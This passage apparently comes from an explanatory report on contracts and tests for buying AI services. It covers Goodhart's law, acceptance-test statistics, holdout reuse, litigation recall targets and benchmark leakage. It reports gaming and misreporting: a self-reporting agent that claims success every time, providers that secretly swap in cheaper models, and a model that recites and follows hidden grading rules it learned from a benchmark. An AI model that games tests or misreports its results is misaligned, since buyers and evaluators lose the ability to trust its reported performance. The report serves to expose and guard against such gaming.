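These contracts can still reward cheating when they have a maximum length. In the paper's example, the client buys at most two tasks. The provider can use a better model, which costs 1 per task and succeeds three times in four, or a free one, which succeeds one time in four. The client pays 2 for a perfect record after one task and 4 for a perfect record after two. If the client commits in advance to one task or to two, a provider that honestly uses the better model earns at least as much as one that cheats by using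 the free model. But if the client leaves after a success on the first task and otherwise stays for the second, the provider earns 0.25 on average with the better model and 0.50 with the free one.

### Paying on the strength of the evidence

The proposed remedy is a contract based on a running likelihood ratio, *M*, which is the probability of the observed results under the cheaper model divided by their probability under the promised one. *M* starts at 1. With the Claude figures, each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. When the client leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum if *M* is at or below 1, and nothing if it is higher. Velasevic and colleagues prove that, of all contracts that keep the provider honest no matter when the client leaves, this one has the smallest maximum payment.

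The fixed sum must be at least the extra cost of honest service divided by the difference between the honest and the cheating provider's chances of passing the test. For the client who leaves at the first success, a failure followed by a success gives an M of 1.05, which is too high, and more failures raise M further. The provider therefore earns the sum only if its first attempt succeeds. An honest provider has a 61% chance of this and a cheating one 50%, so with an extra cost of 28.2 the minimum sum is about 256. For the client who leaves at the first failure, the provider needs two successes before that failure. The chances are 37% for an honest provider and 25% for a cheating one, so with an extra cost of 53.2 the minimum sum is about 436.

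A provider that doesn't know which client it has needs the larger sum, and a client with a different exit rule may require more. At 436, the client who wanted one solution pays an honest provider 266 on average for work that costs 44, and the honest provider still earns nothing 39% of the time. Relaxing the test means honest providers lose their payment less often, but it also raises the sum required.

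The client also needs to know both success rates to calculate M. For clients who don't know them, the paper offers an audit that works like a series of bets against the vendor's promised service level. The client's imaginary stake grows when results fall below that level and shrinks when they exceed it. If the client refuses payment only when the stake has grown more than twentyfold, a vendor that keeps its promise loses its payment at most 5% of the time, however often the client checks the results. This protects honest vendors very well but clients less well, since a vendor could fail the first twelve tasks in a row and still pass if the bets are set to match the Claude figures.

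For pass-or-fail tasks, the remedy is itself a pass mark, because M ends at or below 1 when the provider has succeeded on at least about 56% of its tasks. The objection to pass marks therefore applies here too. The proof compares a provider that keeps to the promised policy with one that follows a particular cheaper policy. A provider that ran the better model until its record looked safe and then switched would be following neither policy, and the contract might not deter it. Velasevic and colleagues say that a contract may not deter alternatives it wasn't designed against, and find that it can even fail to deter a model that is both worse and more expensive than the one it was designed against. In their test on the Claude models in the leaderboard, one contract did deter every alternative, but each alternative was a single model used throughout.

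The paper also assumes that the client has enough power to set the terms, alone or with other clients, and that the client may leave at the moment that most weakens the incentive. It leaves out other market forces, such as competition between providers.

### When a high score is a bad sign

Besides problems with vendor effort, a buyer can go wrong by picking the highest scorer. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, bell-shaped errors in the score do little damage, while power-law errors can make a higher score a sign of lower quality. With exponential errors, higher scores eventually stop indicating quality but do no harm.

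The reversal under a power law comes from how far candidates overshoot a high bar. Suppose a system's score is its quality plus an error, quality runs from 0 to 1, and the bar is a score of 2. A worthless system needs an error of at least 2 to clear the bar, and a perfect system needs at least 1. Under a power law, errors above a large threshold exceed it by a fixed proportion on average. If that proportion is one half, the worthless systems that clear the bar score 3 on average and the perfect ones 2.5. More of the perfect systems clear the bar, but among all the systems that clear it, a higher score suggests lower quality.

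As a rough guide for power-law errors, the paper suggests that a buyer shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49% if scores and quality have a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the error is bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.99 is safe until around the top one in 50 billion. A buyer who knows only the correlation can't tell which kind of error the scores have.

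The same paper simulates a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the system with the best measured score achieved 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. The researchers built the example as an illustration and don't offer it as evidence about real products.

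These results need care when the headline metric is a percentage. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can't have a long upper tail, but the gap between accuracy and true value still can, because the harm from a failure has no such limit. For example, a model might score 99% and miss the one patient whose infection then spreads through a ward.

The theorems about power laws also assume that error and quality are independent. A vendor who games the measure would violate this assumption, because gaming creates error where quality is poor. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When error and quality both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, choosing higher scores still improves quality. When error follows a power law and large errors tend to occur at low quality, pushing the score up can drive quality down to its minimum.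 In the paper's example, this happens faster when the tail is thinner, whereas a simple rule about thick tails would suggest the opposite. A buyer would therefore need to know how the errors arise, which few buyers do.

### Making the measure harder to game

Manheim discusses four features of a measure that make gaming harder, and each has a price.

If the buyer keeps its measure secret, a vendor can't tune a model to it. A hospital, for example, might announce that it will check quality without saying how. But vendors can infer the measure from who gets paid, and managers whose careers depend on good results may leak it. Secrecy therefore works best when a measure is used once and then replaced, as school exams are.

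With randomisation, the vendor knows the possible measures but not their weights. The hospital could draw lots each quarter to decide whether sensitivity, precision or performance on children counts most, which makes it risky for the vendor to optimise for any one of them. But random weights don't reflect what the hospital cares about most, and a vendor that loses money on a bad draw will think the contract unfair.

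Diversification means adding measures. In the two-task model this turns unmeasured work into measured work, so the hospital can pay more strongly for accuracy without causing the vendor to neglect everything else. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected outcome can be very useful, because the contract previously gave that outcome no weight. Diversification is probably the most useful of the four for an ordinary buyer, but it fails if the vendor can game all the measures in the same way. For example, if the vendor has seen the test patients, then sensitivity, precision and calibration will all look good.

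Finally, the buyer can choose part of the measure afterwards. The hospital might collect ten figures and decide at the end of the year which to discard, so that the vendor earns nothing from a figure it has obviously gamed. Manheim would limit this to some parts of the measure and give the decision to someone not directly involved, since a buyer with full discretion could justify whatever it had already decided to pay. The American clause on language models is similar in that it lets the government assess any factor it chooses, but it attaches no sliding payment to the result. Choosing afterwards also delays feedback, so a vendor may not learn until the end of the year about problems it should have fixed months earlier.

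### What the models leave out

Nearly all the contracts in these models need a result that the vendor can't falsify. In Su's (2026) *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an agent that reports its own results without checks claims success every time, whatever the bonus, so the likelihood-ratio test would be useless on its reports. Under the British template, the supplier writes the performance reports, so a buyer would have to verify the figures before any of the more sophisticated payment rules could help.

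The models also treat the vendor as a single decision-maker that maximises profit and knows its costs. A company's sales staff may want to pass the acceptance test while its engineers want to build something good, and a vendor that expects to sell to fifty more hospitals has a reputation to protect. The models can include such motives, as the two-task example includes unpaid hours, but a contract doesn't show how strong they are. It also doesn't show C_au, the number that determines how much unmeasured work suffers. An outsider would need the vendor's internal records to estimate it.

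The limited evidence comes mostly from other industries. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study of electronics firms in which difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of paying independent agents on commission. This fits their theory, but it concerns which contracts firms choose, not how people behave under them. The tests of the AI contracts use real success rates and costs, but they calculate what a provider would do instead of observing a real one.

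Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give one recent case from an AI company. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, noticed worse performance on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes. The model had begun deciding for itself how long to think, and the default effort setting was now medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as a provider saving money at its users' expense. But the changes were also meant to make answers faster, and no payment depended on a measured result, so the case is weak evidence of how a vendor would respond to a contracted target.

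## What passing an acceptance test shows, statistically

A contract that pays for results needs a test, and a test covers only a sample of cases. The score therefore depends partly on chance, even when nobody falsifies anything.

Suppose a contract requires 95% accuracy on 200 cases, so a vendor passes with at most 10 errors. The vendor's system has a true accuracy of 93%, meaning that it would get 93% right over an endless supply of similar cases. If the cases are independent, its chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 0 to 10 errors:

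Σ C(200, k) · 0.07^k · 0.93^(200−k), for k from 0 to 10, = 16.6%.

If a model has a 16.6% chance of passing an acceptance test, it will pass about one time in six. If the contract allows further attempts on new cases, and the vendor changes nothing between them, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.834^5, or about 60%. A pass certificate is therefore hard to interpret unless it records how many attempts came before it.

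### Larger tests and stricter rules

A buyer can test more cases, or it can require the lower confidence limit to exceed the threshold. Under the second rule, the vendor passes only if a system with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring at least as high. The table gives the chance of passing under each combination.

| Test | Errors allowed | True accuracy 93% | True accuracy 95% | True accuracy 97% |
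|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, score of at least 95% | 10 | 16.6% | 58% | 96% |
| 200 cases, lower limit of at least 95% | 4 | 0.14% | 2.6% | 28% |
| 2,000 cases, score of at least 95% | 100 | 0.015% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 cases, lower limit of at least 95% | 83 | under 0.001% | 4% | 99.8% |

With 200 cases, the stricter rule protects the buyer but often rejects good vendors' systems. A system with a true accuracy of 97% has to score 98% to pass, and fails 72% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the rule is fair to both sides, but someone has to find and label ten times as many.

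Even 2,000 patients can be too few to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. If 1% of patients are ill, a test on 2,000 includes about 20 ill ones. A model that catches 16 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

### The same model on different cases

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet in service. Suppose the 93% system gets 98% of easy cases and 78% of hard cases right, and a quarter of the hospital's cases are hard. If only a tenth of the test cases are hard, perhaps because the archive kept the clearest records, the system's expected score rises to 96% and its chance of passing the 200-case test rises from 17% to 82%. A larger sample from the same archive makes the problem worse, raising the chance of passing to about 99% with 2,000 cases.

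The score can also change with the share of patients who are ill, even if no case gets easier. Take a model with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, where specificity is the share of healthy patients who correctly get no alert. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, its accuracy is 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 98 = 96.6%. Where 20% are ill, it is 92.4%. The model passes a 95% threshold in the first clinic and fails it in the second. Since precision rises with prevalence, a vendor that knows the prevalence at both clinics could propose accuracy as the metric for the first and precision for the second.

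Writing sensitivity and specificity into the contract helps, but these can change too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. One reason, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, is that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in the studies it compared them with. (The comparison presumably uses odds, since a percentage could hardly rise that much.)

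The buyer's best protection is to score each group of cases separately and weight each score by that group's share of the buyer's own cases. In the first example, this gives 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 78% = 93%, which is the true figure, even though the test cases came from the easy archive.

### How a hidden test leaks

A vendor can fit a system to a test it has never seen if it can take the test many times and learn the score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes an extreme version. A competitor who knows nothing about the hidden answers submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. For each case, the competitor then submits the most common answer among the kept lists. On average, these lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.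 On a test of 200 cases, 100 random lists are enough to reach a score of about 65%, but the method does no better than a coin toss on new cases.

Competitors usually receive the cases without the answers, but the trick works even if they never see the cases. A vendor whose program runs on the buyer's computers could send 100 versions that treat doubtful cases differently, then combine the versions that scored best. This works because each score reveals a little about the answers. Honest engineers can do the same thing by accident, since they naturally keep changes that raise the score.

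Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated such an accident. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 attributes, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst selected the 500 attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training data, after checking each correlation against the held-out data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out set no longer gave a fair test because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. To find out how far this happens with real models, researchers have re-tested public benchmarks on fresh data.

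### The reusable holdout

The safe but expensive solution is a fresh test set for every attempt. Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse one set, with an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The tester keeps the held-out set secret and chooses a tolerance, such as four percentage points, and a budget for the number of corrections it will give.
2. For each new model, the tester computes the accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
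3. If the gap is below the tolerance, with a little random noise added, the tester reports only the training accuracy. The developer learns that the two figures roughly agree and nothing more.
4. If the gap is larger, the tester reports the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the tester stops answering.

Thresholdout's noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single case. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for protecting the privacy of individuals in databases. In the random-label simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported an accuracy within about four points of the true value. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

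A buyer can adapt this to a contract, because the proof holds wherever the first estimate comes from. The vendor could state its own accuracy, and the buyer would reply only with "close enough" or a noisy correction. The buyer could also choose to correct only exaggerated claims.

According to the paper's formula, however, the guarantee would need about 28 million held-out cases to answer 100 queries to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five corrections. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend these values for direct use, and their experiment succeeded with 10,000 cases and looser settings that the proof doesn't cover. For an ordinary buyer with a few hundred cases, the useful lesson is to give less feedback.

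### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt offer a simpler rule for competitions, where the organiser only needs an accurate figure for each competitor's best submission so far. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. A competitor submits a model, and the organiser scores it on the hidden answers.
3. If the score beats the competitor's previous best by more than the step, the organiser announces it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new best.
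4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score.

A vendor at 92% that submits a model scoring 92.6% sees "92%" again. If its next model scores 93.4%, it sees "93%". Because the announced score can climb only about 100 one-point steps, even thousands of submissions reveal little. In the worst case, the error in the announced best score grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while under ordinary scoring it grows with the square root of that number.

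Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would easily produce. They tried to inflate scores by submitting random answers on a test of 4,000 hidden labels. Scores under the ordinary method soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed nearly correct. They then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm in such a contest, but not that it would correct the rankings in one with heavy overfitting.

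Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A buyer would have the same problem if a vendor's resellers all submitted versions of one product and shared their scores.

### Recall targets in lawsuits

Lawyers have negotiated numeric targets of this kind for years. In American civil cases, each side must hand over its responsive documents, meaning those relevant to the other side's requests. A large company may hold millions of files, so it often uses technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a model learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents. The usual main metric is recall, also called sensitivity, which is the share of responsive documents found.

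The producing side resembles a vendor under contract, since it runs the model and usually does the measuring. It also has little reason to exceed the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) points out that a litigant who would prefer to hand over nothing but owes 80% is no happier when its supplier delivers 90%.

Lewis and colleagues show that a common rule for deciding when to stop a document review is biased. Suppose lawyers draw a random sample that contains 10 responsive documents. They then review the whole collection in the order the model ranks it and stop once they have found eight of the ten, since that suggests 80% recall. On average they will have found only 8/11, or 73%, of all responsive documents, and there is a 68% chance that they have found less than 80%. The estimate is biased because they check it repeatedly and stop the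 first time it reaches the target, which tends to happen when chance has made it too high. Contracts for AI services that clients can cancel at any time raise a similar problem.

Their remedy sets the stopping point in advance. For a recall target *t* and a sample with *r* responsive documents, the lawyers continue until they have found *j* of them, where *j* is the smallest number for which

Σ C(r, k) · t^k · (1−t)^(r−k), for k from 0 to j−1, is at least 95%.

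This is the lower-confidence-limit rule in another form. For 80% recall, the lawyers must find all 14 documents in a sample of 14, 45 in a sample of 50, or 380 in a sample of 457. Larger samples cost more to label but usually save money overall, because the lawyers don't have to search as far beyond the target. In one test on news articles, the highest cost in 100 trials was 14 times higher with 14 sample documents than with 30.

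Another common practice is to sample the unreviewed documents, stop if none is responsive, and otherwise resume the review and sample again later. Lewis and colleagues note that this has the same flaw. It is much like giving the 93% system five attempts.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the selected documents alone can't establish any useful limit on how many relevant ones the search missed. The auditor must sample the rejected documents. If there are a million of them, a random sample of about 3,000 that contains no relevant documents is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1,000 of the million are relevant. For the same reason, a hospital that checks only a model's alerts can't learn how many ill patients the model missed.

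The proof requires the auditors to fix the search method and the audit rule before they look at the labels. They also need to be careful about what they promise, because a low limit on missed documents can still allow low recall. If 1% of documents are relevant, an audit certifying that missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection guarantees a recall of only 50%.

### What courts have approved

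In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois adopted a test for technology-assisted document review. After the review, the producing side draws 500 documents from those it marked responsive, 500 from those a person marked non-responsive, and 2,000 from those the model excluded. A lawyer who knows the case then labels all 3,000 without being told which group each came from. The opposing side receives the results and any non-privileged responsive documents the review missed.

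Suppose the three piles hold 100,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 450, 10 and 40 responsive ones in the samples. Scaling up gives 90,000 responsive documents found, 4,000 wrongly rejected and 20,000 never reviewed, so estimated recall is 90,000 / 114,000, or 79%. If the last sample had contained 30 or 50 responsive documents instead of 40, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 83% or 76%.

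Under the order, an estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but an estimate below or above that range doesn't settle whether the review was adequate. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or duplicates. This makes the target harder to game but gives the parties more to argue about.

Parties can also disagree about labels. In litigation over 3M's military earplugs, the two sides could not agree how many documents in a sample of the excluded pile were relevant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020) adopted their compromise. 3M would review at least 5,000 more documents, then continue in batches of 1,000 until a batch contained fewer than 45 responsive documents or 3M had produced another 32,500. If a batch fell below 45, both sides would review the next one together,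 and 3M would have to resume if they found 65 or more. Joint review addresses the labelling dispute, but 3M could still stop because one batch happened to contain few responsive documents. If 5% of the remaining documents were responsive, about one batch in five would contain fewer than 45, and the joint review would rarely find 65.

### What the certified figure leaves out

A valid recall estimate applies only to the documents that the parties agreed to count. The Broiler Chicken test starts after keyword searches have removed some files. If the searches miss 30% of the responsive documents and the review finds 80% of the rest, overall recall is 56%, although the test would correctly measure 80% for the review. In a later case, the court-appointed special master let the defendants keep their search terms on condition that the final validation covered both the keyword search and the review,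 according to the law firm Sidley's account, *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*.

A recall target also doesn't limit how much irrelevant material a party produces. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, United Airlines produced more than 3.5 million documents, and the plaintiffs said only about 17% were responsive. CloudNine's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch* quotes the court's finding that the production "varied greatly from the control set" in recall and precision. Lewis and colleagues cite the case as an example of sanctions for missing a target, but the order itself gave the plaintiffs more time for discovery. The case isn't evidence of deliberate gaming either. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano collected review protocols from real cases, and their *Vulnerabilities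 in Discovery Tech* (2022) calls for metrics that capture more of a review's quality.

Even an accurate recall figure may be a poor measure of whether a search has answered its question. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) studied searches for medical papers on the accuracy of diagnostic tests. One of its methods stops the search when the evidence shows with enough confidence whether a test's sensitivity is above or below 75%. Across 135 questions, this method found 42% of the relevant papers on average, but reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 93% of the time. Stopping at 70% recall gave the same conclusion as the full evidence 89% of the time. Part of the confidence-based method's advantage came from the 22% of questions on which it never stopped and so read everything.

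A few large studies can settle a medical question, so the remaining papers may add little. But in a lawsuit, a party might find 95% of the responsive documents and still miss the one email that would have decided the case.

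## Re-tests of machine-learning benchmarks on fresh data

The random-label simulations show that a developer can overfit a test without seeing its answers. To find out how often this happens to real models, researchers follow the recipe behind an old benchmark to build a new test set, run existing models on it unchanged, and compare each model's two scores. The difference has three parts:

drop in score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

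The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that came from fitting the model to the original test cases. The distribution gap arises if the new cases are of a slightly different kind, for example a little harder. Sampling error comes from chance in which cases end up in the new set. Only the adaptivity gap can reflect Goodhart's law, but a single re-test measures only the sum of all three, so researchers have to find other ways to separate them.

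### Image classifiers

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) re-tested two benchmarks on which researchers had competed for almost ten years, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet consists of photographs in a thousand. The team drew 2,000 new pictures from the collection used for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Flickr, the photo site used for ImageNet. Two team members labelled the tiny pictures, following the original instructions, and paid online workers labelled the photographs.

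Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Overfitting is the obvious suspect, but the pattern doesn't fit. If developers had been squeezing points out of quirks in the old tests, the newest models would have gained on the old pictures without gaining as much on the new ones. Instead the ranking of the models hardly changed, and straight lines describe the results well:

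CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point on the old test came with more than one extra point on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the distribution gap explains most of the drop, though they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

A second experiment supports them. At least ten workers had judged whether each candidate photograph belonged in its category. When the team built a test from the photographs that workers chose most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test. When the team matched the original's mix of easy and doubtful photographs as closely as it could, accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original. The labels were correct in both sets, so the 14-point difference came from how the team selected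 photographs, which most people would consider a detail of data cleaning.

Researchers and buyers comparing bidders could find this reassuring, because the better models had also scored higher on the old benchmarks. It would not reassure a buyer enforcing a minimum score, since by the ImageNet formula a system that scored 80% on the original test would get about 69% on the new photographs even if nobody had cheated.

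### Competitions with a private final test

Kaggle competitions largely avoid the distribution gap, because the site randomly splits a single set of test cases into a public and a private part. Competitors receive all the cases without the answers and don't know which part each case belongs to. They see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide who wins at the end. The difference between the two scores estimates the adaptivity gap fairly directly.

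*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared these scores across 120 competitions that each drew at least 1,000 submissions, and in one case more than 35,000. It found little overfitting. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The exceptions matter more to buyers. In some, the organisers had not split the cases at random, and competitors could exploit the differences between the resulting sets. Others had very small tests, such as one with 500 reviews in total and another with brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum to guard against overfitting, far more than the 200 in the last section's acceptance test.

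Most competitors probably weren't trying to exploit the public scores, but some have. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team at the top of the public ranking said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it came eighth on the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle problems, uses only the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. The Ladder's rationed feedback isn't a complete defence. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in it that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small.

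### Fresh school mathematics problems

Language models can overfit in a way that the image classifiers mostly couldn't, because developers train language models on internet text, which may include the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this effect on GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from language models, and called the set GSM1k.

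The team took more care than most to show that the new problems were no harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. The team also tested two language models that predate GSM8k and found little difference between their scores on the old and new problems. This is a weak check because one of the models, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set.

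The results varied widely between models, all of them from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | GSM8k (old) | GSM1k (new) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
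| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Here the ranking did change. A buyer relying on the old test would have chosen Math-Shepherd, which scored two points higher than Claude 3 Opus, but Claude scored seven points higher on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Many did much worse on the new problems, and the researchers call this evidence of Goodhart's law.

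The strongest models of the time lost almost no accuracy. Their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

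Leaked questions explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test questions, a sign of having trained on them, tended to lose more points, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score fell a great deal, although the model did not assign the questions especially high probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward good reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about the answers. Developers can also collect training problems that resemble the test, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. A vendor could therefore truthfully promise that it never trained on the test cases and still deliver an overfitted system.

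### Choosing which result to publish

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes feed a public ranking that scores models on a scale like the one used for chess players. Developers can't simply memorise the test, because visitors keep asking new questions. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some companies could improve their position by choosing which scores became public.

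The researchers examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that a few companies had entered many unreleased versions of their models under anonymous labels. These companies could then release the best version and keep the other scores private. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The highest of 27 noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck, which is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

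The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. A simulation in the paper suggested gains of about 100 points, enough for a model to win 64% of its contests against an equally good rival that had been entered only once. LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain is about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, or a 51.6% win rate, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

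Much of this gap arises because the two sides simulated different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the researchers drew scores from a bell curve whose width they chose. The operators simulated identical versions, whose scores differ only by luck. If voters really like some versions more than others, picking the best one brings a gain that new votes won't remove. LMArena regards that gain as a real improvement and a good reason to allow private testing. It is an improvement for customers who want what the voters want, but a hospital may care more about whether answers are correct than whether people like them.

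One episode comes close to a vendor preparing a special version for a test. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the ranking's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model they had listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking. The metric was public, Meta had adapted a model to it, and customers were getting a different model. But no one has shown that any customer's payment depended on the ranking.

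Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which might help them train models to do well there. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test called ArenaHard. LMArena replies that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how real voters would respond. It also says that its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and applies to every company. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had its own models on the ranking, and LMArena was defending its product.

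The site, now called Arena, still allows developers to test several versions privately. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena keeps a score earned before a model's release marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who want a listing before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

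### Leaked tests in 2026

Benchmark leaks persist even as models get stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four public base models, which are language models before the extra training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the official answers, although none of this was in the input. One even reproduced a typo from the original.

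Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their official solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

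The recalculated figure understates a model's true ability where the model could have solved a leaked question unaided, and overstates it where the model had learned a question without reciting it word for word. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways for test questions to enter training data, including copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts that discuss the solutions, and deliberate inclusion. The figure can't show whether anyone intended to cheat, because accidental and deliberate inclusion could leave the same trace.

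The study also repeated two earlier experiments on finished models. In one, researchers had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the score of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with ImageNet, part of the drop could be because the changed tasks were harder.

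The other experiment, which is harder to explain away, used Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks whose grading scripts are hidden from the model during the test. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't give the singers' vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the grading script checks. During normal work, it stated apparent hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, according to an automatic judge. In the original experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it. A customer with the same kind of task but different requirements could therefore get worse work from a model because it had learned the test.

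Some benchmark makers now keep their questions private from the start. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, publishes only sample questions, on the grounds that researchers can sometimes detect a leak but can never undo it.

### Right once and right every time

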